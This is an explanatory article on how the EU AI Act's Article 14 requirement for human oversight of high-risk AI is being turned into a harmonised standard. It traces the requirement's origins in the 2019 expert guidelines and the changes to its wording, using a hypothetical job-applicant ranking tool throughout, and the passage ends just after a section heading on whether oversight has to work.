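# How the EU's requirement for human oversight of AI became a technical standard

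## What is a harmonised standard, and why does it matter for human oversight?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person has the task and the means to monitor an AI system, correct it and, if necessary, stop it. The European Union (EU) requires this for high-risk AI systems under the AI Act, its general law on AI, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 14 of the Act requires, in general terms, that developers design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The EU relies on a technical standard for the practical detail, which two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting as prEN 18229-3.

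The drafters intend this text to become a harmonised standard. A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised standards body writes at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, to show companies how to meet a legal requirement. Companies don't have to follow it, but those that do gain a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities must start from the assumption that their products meet the requirements the standard covers.

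### Goals in the law, methods in the standard

The EU divided the work this way long before it regulated AI. Since 1985, EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards, according to the European Commission's reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. An essential requirement is a general goal, usually one of safety or health, that a product must meet before anyone may sell it. For example, the law might require that a device not endanger its user, and the standard would then give the temperature or pressure the device has to withstand and the test that shows whether it does.

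Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, trace how the AI Act adopted this scheme, including the CE mark, which a manufacturer uses to declare that its product complies with EU law. Products with the mark can circulate freely across the Union, where differing national requirements once held up trade. Earlier product law protected health and safety and, less often, the environment. Under the AI Act, the scheme must also protect fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination.

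The Act places its heaviest requirements on high-risk AI systems. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a paper from the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), describes these as systems that could do significant harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples include some systems used in hiring, credit, policing and medical devices. The provider is the organisation that develops such a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work.

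A company that makes software for ranking job applicants and sells it under its own name is the software's provider. The software scores each application for a vacancy and shows a recruiter the list, with the highest scores first. An employer that buys the software to fill its vacancies is a deployer. The recruiter works for the employer, and the provider may never meet the person who is supposed to oversee its product.

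The provider's engineers would struggle to know from Article 14 alone when they had done enough, and two competent engineers could build quite different products from the same sentence. Does the recruiter need to see the reasons for a score, or only the score? Is a button for reordering the list sufficient? If the company ought to test whether recruiters notice a bad ranking, how many recruiters should take part, and how bad should the ranking be?

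The JRC expected a standard to answer only part of this, by setting clear requirements for how a provider selects oversight measures, builds them in and tests whether they work. These measures range from techniques that make a system's decisions easier to understand, to the design of the screen, to training for users, and no document could prescribe the right mix for every system. At best, the ranking company will find in the standard it buys a procedure that produces results someone else can verify, rather than a drawing of the correct screen.

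### From request to citation

A harmonised standard begins with a standardisation request, a decision in which the European Commission tells the standards bodies what to write and by when. The Commission issued its first AI request in 2023, before the AI Act had passed, and an amended one in 2025. The request covers ten areas, including human oversight, according to the Commission's public questions and answers on AI standards.

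CEN and CENELEC, both private organisations, gave the drafting to a joint committee, JTC 21, which they had set up in June 2021. Experts join it through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend as observers, explain the Act and point out where a text departs from it, but they do not draft. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said that it may check that a standard fits the law and that the committee followed the procedure, but that beyond this it has no power to interfere with the technical content.

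CENELEC's *HAS assessment process (Innovative process)* sets out the stages a draft must then pass ("HAS" stands for harmonised standards assessment). When the committee considers its text technically ready, staff at the standards bodies' management centre check it, and an assessor compares it with the request and the law. National standards bodies then collect comments and vote in a public enquiry, during which any interested party can submit objections. The committee revises the text and submits it to a final formal vote, a step it may skip if the enquiry went well and the text has not changed technically. A document's prefix shows its stage: prEN at the enquiry, FprEN at the formal vote, and EN once the bodies have adopted it.

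The Commission must assess an adopted standard before it can have legal effect under the AI Act. In other fields the Commission can hire outside consultants to do this, but for the AI Act it has chosen to use its own AI Office, with help from the JRC. In a rehearsal in February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts that existed at the time and found problems with their level of detail, scope and structure, and with how the standards fitted together.

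They worked from a checklist that the Commission had agreed with the standards bodies. A standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Its requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of a company. That last criterion is hard to apply to human oversight. Whether a recruiter catches a bad ranking depends partly on the screen, which the provider designs, and partly on the recruiter's training, workload and standing in the firm, which the employer controls. A product standard can easily cover the design of the screen, but it is much less clear how far it can cover the factors that the employer controls.

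If the assessment goes well, the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. Practitioners call this citation, and the presumption of conformity applies from that moment. The European Parliament and the member states can still object, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. So far, only one standard for high-risk AI has completed this process. The Commission announced the citation of EN 18286:2026, a standard on quality management, on 19 October 2026, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es). The standard on human oversight is still a draft.

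### Why firms follow a voluntary standard

Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a high-risk system that conforms to a cited standard, or to parts of one, is presumed to conform to the Act's requirements "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". In practice this shifts the burden of proof. Suppose an authority suspects that recruiters cannot really oversee the ranking software. If the provider has followed a cited standard on oversight, the authority has to show that the product falls short. Otherwise, the provider has to show that its own solution satisfies Article 14, without an agreed benchmark to refer to.

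The law allows providers to take that second route, and some may have good reasons to do so, for instance because their product works in a way the committee never considered. Gornet and Maxwell doubt that many companies will. They cite the Court of Justice's 2012 Fra.Bo judgment, which recognised that a standard can become compulsory in practice when every other way of showing compliance costs more and takes longer. They also cite an adviser to the same court, Advocate General Medina, who considered proving compliance without the standard a commercial risk no manufacturer would take. The ranking company will probably reach the same conclusion, buy the text from a national standards body, work through it clause by clause and record how the product meets each one.

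A presumption of conformity is weaker than a certificate of quality, though. An authority can rebut it. Gornet and Maxwell cite breast implants and glucose monitors that carried the CE mark and turned out to be seriously defective.

The influence of these standards has also changed their legal status. In the James Elliott case of 2016, the Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, although private bodies write them. In the Public.Resource.Org case of March 2024, it found an overriding public interest in the disclosure of four harmonised standards that had been behind a paywall. The Commission reads that judgment as applying only once a standard has been cited. Until then, it argues, it must refuse access to preparatory documents because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. By the Commission's account, a job applicant who wants to know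 what oversight the committee has in mind can review and comment on the draft during the public enquiry, but cannot expect the Commission to release the minutes of the meetings that produced it. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the European Ombudsman called for more openness because of the secrecy around the drafting.

### Annex ZA

An annex at the back of a harmonised standard shows how far the standard "covers" the law's requirements, in a table that matches them with the standard's clauses. It is called Annex ZA in CEN standards and Annex ZZ in CENELEC standards.

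For a provider, this table may be the most important page in the document. In a hypothetical example, the finished standard on human oversight has a row for the recruiter's ability to stop the ranking software, but none for the duty to help the recruiter stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system says. A company that followed every clause would have the presumption for the stop function. For automation bias, Article 14 would still bind it in full, and it would have to produce its own proof, just like a company that had never bought the standard. Following a clause that isn't in the table gives no presumption, even if the clause contains excellent engineering advice.

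The standards bodies can also remove the annex. If a committee cannot resolve the problems an assessor has found before the formal vote, CENELEC's procedure allows it to propose separating the standard from the legislation, temporarily or permanently, by deleting the annex and every other link to the law. The technical clauses could stay the same, and companies could still buy and apply them, but doing so would not give them the presumption of conformity.

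Other documents that a compliance officer might use never carried a presumption of conformity. According to the JRC, a text with only guidance and recommendations cannot support one, since it sets no requirements to conform to. JTC 21 is preparing a guide to the AI standards, but the guide will give no presumption, according to its abstract in StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*. International standards do not automatically give one either. The Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, as a way to meet the Act's quality management requirement, but rejected it because its concept of risk differs from the Act's. The JRC had noticed the same problem in international AI standards generally. They tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act is concerned with the individuals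 whom the AI affects. For the ranking software, these would be the applicants, who are not the provider's customers.

### When a standard is missing or falls short

Gornet and Maxwell have a deeper worry about using standards for this purpose. A product safety standard can set a threshold, such as a minimum resistance to fire, but a threshold for discrimination would in effect set how much discrimination the law tolerates. They think that judgement belongs to regulators and courts, and that a standard on such matters should supply only measures, procedures and a common vocabulary.

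The argument also applies to human oversight, though less strongly. A provider can insert errors into a ranking and count how many recruiters catch. A standard could require the provider to run that test and report the result, without setting the share of errors that recruiters must find. But it would not settle whether the oversight is good enough, which is what an applicant cares about most. A company might then earn the presumption of conformity by running a sound test that showed rather poor oversight. Having no standard seems worse, because each provider would invent its own test and authorities would lose the uniform method of assessment that Gornet and Maxwell count among the benefits of standards.

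As a fallback, Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to adopt common specifications, which are technical rules it issues itself through an implementing act. It may do so if the standards bodies turn down its request, miss the deadline, deliver something that does not comply with the request or deal insufficiently with fundamental rights. There must also be no cited standard for the relevant requirements and no prospect of one within a reasonable period. Common specifications bring the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. Once the Commission cites a standard, it must repeal any common specifications, or parts of them, that cover the same requirements.

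If the Commission issued common specifications on human oversight and the ranking company used its own design instead, Article 41 would require it to justify that the design meets the Act's requirements to at least an equivalent level. Article 40 imposes no such duty on a company that chooses not to follow a harmonised standard.

The Commission has been reluctant to use this power. It told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delays in JTC 21 and mentioned guidance as a possible stopgap. It was not planning common specifications at that stage, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment. The EU's lawmakers instead postponed the high-risk requirements, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives the late arrival of standards as one reason. For software like the ranking tool, the requirements now start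 to apply on 2 December 2027.

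## What did the EU's expert group mean by human agency and oversight?

Article 14 grew out of a non-binding document, the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, a panel advising the European Commission, presented the guidelines on 8 April 2019. The first of their seven requirements for AI systems is "human agency and oversight". The group had published a draft in December 2018 and received more than 500 comments on it, according to the Commission's official web page for the guidelines, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

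The group had 52 members from companies, universities and civil society. Its chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, came from business. Airbus, Bosch, Google, IBM and SAP each had someone in the group, as did the consumer organisation BEUC, the trade union confederation ETUC and the digital rights organisation Access Now. The academics included philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists.

The guidelines had no legal force, so a company could ignore them unless an existing law, such as data protection law, required the same thing.

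### Fundamental rights, agency and oversight

The first requirement has three parts. Under "fundamental rights", the group asked developers to assess any system that might put people's rights at risk before building it. The assessment should show whether the developer can reduce the risk or justify it as necessary in a democratic society. Outsiders should also have a way to report problems later. The company that makes the job-ranking software would ask, before its engineers wrote any code, whether scoring by unbroken work experience might put parents at a disadvantage. The company would also need a channel for complaints once the product was on the market.

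The expert group used "human agency" to mean people's ability to make their own informed decisions about AI systems. It said people should have the knowledge and tools to understand these systems and, where possible, challenge them. It warned against systems that influence behaviour in ways people can hardly detect, including manipulation, deception and conditioning. EU data protection law already gave people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the group treated this right as central to human agency.

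The guidelines mostly attribute agency to "users", which fits hiring badly because the user of ranking software is the recruiter, not the applicant who may miss out on the job. The group's later assessment list distinguishes the "end-user" of a system from the "subject", meaning anyone the system affects.

The group said that human oversight helps ensure that an AI system does not undermine human autonomy or cause other harm. Oversight is therefore partly a means of protecting agency, but one can exist without the other. A recruiter might carefully check every score while applicants never learn that software ranked them. Or an employer might fully inform applicants and let them appeal, but have nobody monitor the software from day to day. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) still uses the group's seven requirements to train engineers and ethics reviewers, but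 splits the first into "Oversight" and "Human Autonomy and Agency" so that trainees can find more specific measures for each.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The guidelines name three ways to organise oversight, using vocabulary that predates them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm; to the debate on autonomous weapons, where the person authorises serious actions; and to machine learning, where the person's responses help train the model. A recruiter could fill all three roles at once by spotting a bad score, approving a rejection and supplying corrections for the software's next version.

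The group defined *human-in-the-loop* as the "capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system". With the ranking software, the recruiter would be able to intervene on each application before its score had any effect. The definition requires only the capability, so the recruiter need not change any scores, or even look at them all. It also doesn't specify what counts as a decision cycle. If each score is a cycle, the recruiter needs access to every applicant's result, but if the finished list is the cycle, approving the list with one click might be enough.

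*Human-on-the-loop* means that people can intervene during the system's design cycle and monitor its operation. The employer's personnel staff might help the provider decide what counts as relevant experience, and then check every month whether the software ranks older applicants at the bottom unusually often. They would probably notice such a pattern but could easily miss a single good applicant whom the software had scored badly.

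This second definition is the loosest, because it does not specify that the person who monitors the system can also stop it. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a lawyers' summary of the guidelines from In Principle, reduces the mode to ongoing monitoring and leaves out the design phase. In *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"*, the legal scholar Kobi Leins objects to the term itself. Leins cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a missile warning to be false and did not pass it on as an attack, and argues that merely being "on the loop" of a running system will almost certainly not let anyone pause, question and stop it as Petrov did.

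*Human-in-command*, the broadest arrangement, is the ability to oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide when and how to use it. This would be a job more for the employer's management than for the recruiter. Managers might keep the software out of apprenticeship hiring, where applicants have little experience to score, or let recruiters depart from the ranking without giving reasons. They could also decide not to use the software at all.

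A sensible employer would probably combine these arrangements. Later official definitions can be narrower. The EU's data protection supervisor defines human oversight of automated decision-making as requiring at least one human operator who actively monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene (EDPS, 2025). A director who only decides whether to buy the ranking software would be "in command" in the expert group's sense, but would not meet that definition.

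### Less oversight, more testing

The group did not treat human-in-the-loop as the ideal. Intervention in every decision cycle, it wrote, "in many cases is neither possible nor desirable".

One obstacle is the number of decisions. If 400 people apply for a vacancy and a recruiter needs three minutes to check each score against the application, checking them all takes 20 hours. The employer bought the software to avoid this work.

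Human oversight is also difficult when a system has to act quickly. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Borg, Bronson and colleagues, 2021) examines a research prototype that brakes a car for pedestrians. If the radar indicates a collision in less than four seconds, the software analyses a camera image and brakes if it finds a pedestrian. Asking the driver for approval first would take too long. The driver can still brake if the software misses a pedestrian, but if the software brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there, the car behind may hit the vehicle. Borg and colleagues therefore considered false alarms the main hazard.

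Hiring has a similar asymmetry. A recruiter who reads the applications at the top of the list will notice a weak candidate among them, but may never open the application of a strong candidate ranked 300th. With the same screen and powers, the recruiter can therefore be a good check on candidates being ranked too high but almost no check on candidates being ranked too low.

The group said that, other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over an AI system, the more extensive the testing and the stricter the governance must be. If software ranks 400 applications and recruiters will read only the first 20, the provider should test the bottom of the list especially thoroughly before release. For example, it could run the software on applications that experienced recruiters have already rated and count how many strong ones rank too low to be read. The employer could have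 someone read a random sample of low-ranked applications each month.

This seems right, but the group did not specify how much extra testing would make up for a given reduction in oversight, or whether any amount of testing could make up for having no oversight. The rule is also risky to apply in reverse. A provider might decide that its system needs less testing because a recruiter reviews the output, which would be a mistake if the recruiter misses most of the errors.

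### The assessment list

The guidelines came with a provisional list of questions to help organisations apply the requirements. According to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, more than 350 stakeholders took part in a pilot in the second half of 2019, and the group presented the final list, known as ALTAI, on 17 July 2020. In *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the High-Level Expert Group on AI reports that it shortened the list after the pilot, removed overlaps and distinguished more clearly between legal obligations and recommendations.

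*Human Agency and Oversight*, a handbook entry from the TAILOR research project, counts 19 questions in ALTAI on the first requirement. Most of them concern agency. They cover whether people know that an algorithm produced a decision or that they are talking to a machine, and whether they might become attached or addicted to the system. They also cover whether users could come to over-rely on it and whether the organisation has procedures to prevent that. Over-reliance is the most pressing of these concerns for the ranking software, since a recruiter may gradually stop reading applications below tenth place.

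Only five questions deal with oversight. The organisation must first state whether its system is self-learning or autonomous, and whether a person is in the loop, on the loop or in command. It must then state whether the overseers have had specific training in how to exercise oversight, whether it can detect and respond to harmful effects, and whether there is a "stop button" or a procedure for safely aborting an operation. The stop button was later included in Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act. *The Law of Stop* (2026) identifies this as the only provision in the Act that requires a built-in capacity to halt.

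The last question is about special control measures for self-learning or autonomous systems. Suppose the ranking software keeps learning from the employer's hiring decisions. A recruiter who learned its weak spots in January may be looking for the wrong errors by June. If recruiters accept its suggestions too readily, the software will learn from those decisions too.

Borg and colleagues answered the list's questions about the braking system on behalf of an invented supplier. To counter over-reliance, they suggested a dashboard light that tells the driver whether the system is working within the conditions it was designed for. They classified the oversight as human-on-the-loop, because the software brakes without the driver's approval, and found no procedure for aborting a braking decision as it happens. From this they concluded that the list's question about training applied to the supplier's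 developers, who needed proper training in oversight.

The question about detecting harmful behaviour exposed a larger gap. Two planned versions of the system would store camera images and radar data for engineers to analyse afterwards. The engineers could find missed pedestrians by comparing the software's output with the driver's braking, but to find false alarms they would need the driver to report them, perhaps with a feedback button. Two simpler versions had no such features because they were not connected to any network. This is a single exercise on a research prototype, but it suggests that the list can lead engineers to concrete design choices. It also shows that a bad answer can have little effect, since the system had no way to abort its decisions and the assessment moved on to other measures.

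That was by design, since ALTAI is a self-assessment. Organisations can choose the questions that seem relevant and add their own. The results are confidential, according to the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI*, so a job applicant would have no right to see the ranking company's answers. Prégent and Grinbaum defend checklists as a way to start a discussion, but acknowledge the common criticism that they encourage a "tick-box" attitude, in which people believe that answering the questions guarantees compliance. For example, a company could truthfully tick the box for training after showing an hour-long video. There was also no established way to score the answers. Four years later, *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found little research on specific metrics for human agency and oversight.

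### Criticism from inside the group

The European Commission was pleased with the expert group's work. It wrote in its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)168* (2019) that stakeholders had on the whole welcomed the practical nature of the guidelines. Some of the group's members were less satisfied.

Fanny Hidvegi of Access Now was one of the expert group's 52 members. Access Now supported the aims of the guidelines, but in *Algorithmic accountability* it called them only a first step, pointed out that they were voluntary and urged the EU to turn to human rights. This criticism is hard to answer on oversight, because the employers with the most reason to avoid scrutiny of their hiring software were also the least likely to adopt voluntary guidelines.

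Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and also a member, went much further. In the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019, he called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and accused the industry of using ethics debates to delay regulation. He and Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando had been responsible for drawing up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Their list included AI systems that people can no longer understand and control. By Metzinger's account, industry representatives and other members insisted on removing the term "red lines", and the final text used "critical concerns" instead.

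His complaint is relevant to the first requirement. A red line would prohibit the use of any system that nobody can control. The rule the group adopted requires more testing and stricter governance for a system that people can hardly oversee, and lets the developer go ahead once it has provided them. This approach seems reasonable for ranking software, because a ban on every system that recruiters cannot fully check would rule out many useful tools. It is less reassuring for systems that could do serious damage before anyone understood what they were doing.

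### The White Paper of February 2020

While the group was still revising its list, the Commission proposed legal requirements for high-risk AI, including human oversight, in its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* of 19 February 2020. Human agency was no longer a requirement of its own, although protecting human autonomy remained one of the purposes of oversight. The Commission gave four examples of oversight and said that the right type and degree would depend on the system's use and its effects on people.

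| When people exercise control | The Commission's example | The same form in the ranking software |
|---|---|---|
| Before the output takes effect | Only a person may reject an application for social security benefits | No rejection goes out until a recruiter has reviewed and confirmed it |
| After the output has taken effect | An AI system may reject a credit card application, but a person must be able to review the case afterwards | The software sends rejections, and a recruiter can re-examine them |
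| While the system is running | A person can stop a driverless car that is not operating safely | A recruiter notices strange rankings and switches the software off |
| During design | A driverless car must stop operating when poor visibility makes its sensors less reliable | The software refuses to score applications in a language for which the provider has not tested it |

These forms are easier to apply than the group's three modes because each specifies when the control takes place. In the first, a recruiter reviews rejections before they take effect, so the applicant need not do anything. If review comes only afterwards, as in the second, someone has to notice the mistake, and by then the employer may have filled the job.

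It is debatable whether the design limits in the last row count as human oversight, since nobody has to be watching when they take effect. They may still protect people better than a tired overseer would. *The Law of Stop* argues that it is sometimes safest for a machine to stop itself and then call a person.

None of the four examples covers a manager's decision to leave the software switched off, which the expert group had called human-in-command. Article 14 brought back the power to decide not to use a system in a particular situation, and gave it to the person who oversees the system.

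## What does Article 14 require, and how did its wording change?

Article 14 has five paragraphs. The first four describe the kind of product the provider must supply, and the fifth adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance. The Commission proposed the article on 21 April 2021. The Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, and the European Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023. Negotiators then agreed on the text that became law in 2024.

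Two documents show where each change came from. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, prints Parliament's amendments next to the Commission's wording. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating note from November, adds the Council's version and the draft deal. The European Commission's *Article 14*, part of its online edition of the Act, gives the final wording.

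### Effective oversight, in proportion to the risk

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that they "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. The design must include suitable interface tools, such as the recruiter's screen and controls in the ranking software. This wording has barely changed since 2021. Parliament wanted to add that overseers must have support, authority and enough "AI literacy", meaning a working knowledge of AI. It also wanted systems to allow a thorough investigation after an incident. In the final Act, Article 26 makes deployers responsible for the overseers' competence and authority, and Article 14 does not mention investigations.

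Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. This applies to reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as to proper use. If the ranking company can foresee that busy employers will reject everyone below a certain score without reading the applications, it has to plan its oversight measures accordingly, even if its manual forbids the practice.

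Parliament wanted to add the environment to this list of concerns and to emphasise decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or other significant effects. The final text includes neither addition. The second would have been an odd emphasis, because software that only advises a recruiter can do just as much damage if the recruiter always agrees with it.

Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build a measure into the product, where technically feasible, or identify one for the deployer to carry out. For example, the ranking company could program its software to hold back every rejection until a recruiter has opened the application, or it could instruct employers to have a second recruiter read 20 low-ranked applications a month. The article permits either type on its own, but the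 provider must identify the measure before the product goes on sale. A manual that only advised employers to oversee the software appropriately would not identify a measure.

The expert group had called for more testing where people could exercise less oversight. Paragraph 3 instead calls for stronger oversight of riskier or more autonomous systems, though autonomy often makes a system harder to oversee. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a paper on AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, argues that Article 14 assumes a kind of control that is hard to establish over such systems in practice.

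*Recital 73* partly addresses this problem. Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself. According to Recital 73, the provider's measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that the system has built-in operational constraints that it cannot override and that it responds to its human operator. The system should also help the overseer decide whether, when and how to step in.

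These constraints appear only in the recital, and only "where appropriate", so VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), an overview from a German technology association, overstates the law when it presents them as requirements for providers. Building them in is still good engineering advice. If the ranking company's email component accepts rejections only from a recruiter's account, an error in the scoring model cannot by itself trigger a rejection email.

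### The five abilities

Paragraph 4 is the most specific part of the article. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it are able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
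- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state

For the ranking software, understanding the system's limitations might mean knowing that the model handles career breaks badly. To interpret the output correctly, a recruiter would need to know that a score of 80 does not mean an 80% chance of doing well in the job. The ability to override the output would let the recruiter shortlist the candidate ranked 300th. A safe state is less obvious for software than for a machine with moving parts. If a recruiter stops the ranking after 200 of 400 applications, the unscored ones should not appear at the bottom of the list as if the software had rated them poorly.

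The qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate" applies to all five abilities, including the stop function. A provider that leaves one out could therefore argue that it was not appropriate or proportionate, though it would need a good reason.

Several of these points changed considerably during the negotiations.

| Point | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
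| Proportionality in paragraph 3 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Specific risks, "level of automation" and context | Risks, "level of autonomy" and context of use |
| Qualifier in paragraph 4 | "as appropriate to the circumstances" | "as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances" | Same as the Council | "as appropriate and proportionate" |
| Understanding the system's capacities and limitations | "fully understand" | "understand" | "be aware of and sufficiently understand the relevant" ones | "properly understand the relevant" ones |
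| Anomalies | Monitoring so that people can detect and address signs of them "as soon as possible" | Same | Same | Monitoring "in view of detecting and addressing" them |
| Stopping the system | A stop button or similar procedure | Same | Adds a halt in a safe state, with two exceptions | Keeps the safe state, drops the exceptions |
| Checking a biometric match | Two people | Two people, separately, with an exemption for police and border authorities, among others | Two people with competence, training and authority | Combines all three versions |

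The Commission's "fully understand" would have been very hard to satisfy, because nobody fully understands a large neural network, including the engineers who trained it. A strict authority could have used those words against almost any modern system, though more probably everyone would have ignored them. The final wording is more realistic because it doesn't require a recruiter to know how the model calculates a score, only which kinds of applicant it tends to score wrongly.

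The passage on anomalies changed less noticeably. In 2021 the overseer had to be able to monitor the system so that people could detect and address signs of trouble as soon as possible. Now the overseer must be able to monitor it with a view to detecting and addressing trouble, which makes this a purpose of monitoring rather than a result and removes the time pressure.

The clause on automation bias has the same substance as in 2021. It requires only that people be able to stay aware of the tendency, although VDE lists "prevention of automation bias" among the things human oversight must ensure. A recruiter who knows about automation bias can still accept a bad ranking. Parliament proposed a separate duty for providers, in Article 16, to ensure that overseers are specifically made aware of automation bias and of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already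 believes. The Act does not include this duty.

Parliament succeeded in adding the safe state, but not the two exceptions it had attached to the stop function. Under its version, a person would not have needed the ability to stop a system if interfering increased the risks, or if it would harm performance judged against the generally acknowledged state of the art. The first exception addresses a real problem, since switching off a medical device during treatment could hurt the patient, but requiring a safe state already deals with much of that problem. The second exception was far too broad. A provider whose software ranked applicants better than the average recruiter could have argued that any interruption would harm performance, and left out the stop button.

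The negotiators seem to have hesitated over whether to keep the idea that human interference should not increase the risks or reduce performance. A remark beside the draft deal in the November 2023 note retains it, but neither the final Article 14 nor recital 73 includes it.

### Two people for one match

Under paragraph 5, the deployer of a remote biometric identification system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. For example, if a football club lawfully uses face recognition at its gates to find banned supporters, two members of staff must each check a match, perhaps by comparing the camera image with the photograph on file, before a steward turns the supporter away.

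Recital 73 justifies the rule by noting that an incorrect match can have serious consequences, but it also limits the burden. The two people may work for the same organisation or different ones, and one of them may be the person operating the system. It could be enough for the system's logs to record both verifications automatically. The article does not specify whether the second person may see the first person's answer before giving their own. Seeing it could easily make the second check a formality.

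The Council introduced a large exemption. The rule does not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers double verification disproportionate. In late November 2023, paragraph 5 was the only paragraph of Article 14 still under negotiation. The Council's presidency, which rotates among the member states, proposed to keep this exemption along with almost all the others for law enforcement, arguing that the authorities "must be able to continue to use artificial intelligence in their vital work".

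Police and border authorities are among the most likely users of such systems, and a false match can lead to a person being detained, so the exemption removes the second check where it may be needed most. The exemption is available only where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate, and the rest of Article 14 still applies. Other provisions of the Act prohibit police from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a remote biometric match, so at least one person has to be involved.

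### What the employer has to do

Being able to override a ranking is of little use to a recruiter whose employer discourages it. Article 26 therefore requires deployers, such as employers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and make sure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. If the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, employers must also tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

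"Authority" and "support" could be strict requirements. A recruiter who has to justify every departure from the ranking to an impatient manager arguably lacks authority, even if the software allows those departures. Support might include enough time to read the applications, but Article 26 does not mention time or set a maximum number of cases per overseer.

*Regulating AI Agents* describes these duties as rather limited. It interprets the monitoring duty as requiring only passive observation, plus suspension when risks arise, and argues that the general duty to follow instructions does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight mechanisms. The only explicit oversight duty is to choose suitable people and support them.

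*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the Act requires only the provider to enable awareness of automation bias, although the bias occurs among the deployer's staff. Psychological research attributes the bias partly to the system's design, but also to individual, motivational and organisational factors on the deployer's side.

The instructions for use offer a partial way around this. Article 13 requires them to describe the oversight measures, and Article 26 requires the employer to follow them. The ranking company could therefore write that one recruiter should review no more than 60 applications a day. Whether an authority would enforce such a limit is uncertain, partly because Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it implements the provider's measures. Providers also have a commercial reason to avoid strict instructions, since an employer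 comparing two products will probably prefer the one whose instructions require less staff time.

### The 2026 amendment

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, did not change the wording of Article 14. The Commission's edition of the Act marks new and amended passages, and Article 14 has none. Article 26 also appears to be unchanged. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an overview, lists 11 changes to the Act, none of them to Article 26. A minor edit to Article 26 is still possible, because the overview is incomplete. It omits the wider scope for testing AI systems in real-world conditions, which the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) describe.

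The amendment postponed both articles. They now apply from December 2027 to hiring and the other uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by older safety laws, such as medical devices.

It also weakened Article 4, which used to require providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff and now requires them only to take measures to support it. Parliament had wanted Article 14 to make the same literacy a condition for overseers. Under Article 26, the employer still has to choose a competent and trained person, so the change should matter less for designated overseers than for everyone else who works with the software.

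Until the end of 2027, an employer that wants assurance about oversight has to get it from the seller. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on contract penalties and human oversight, argues that for now only contracts might settle whether the human fallback in an AI system is real. An employer could insist on a clause that makes the seller pay if the stop function fails.

### Does the oversight have to work?

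Legal writers disagree about whether Article 14 requires oversight that works or only a system that makes oversight possible.

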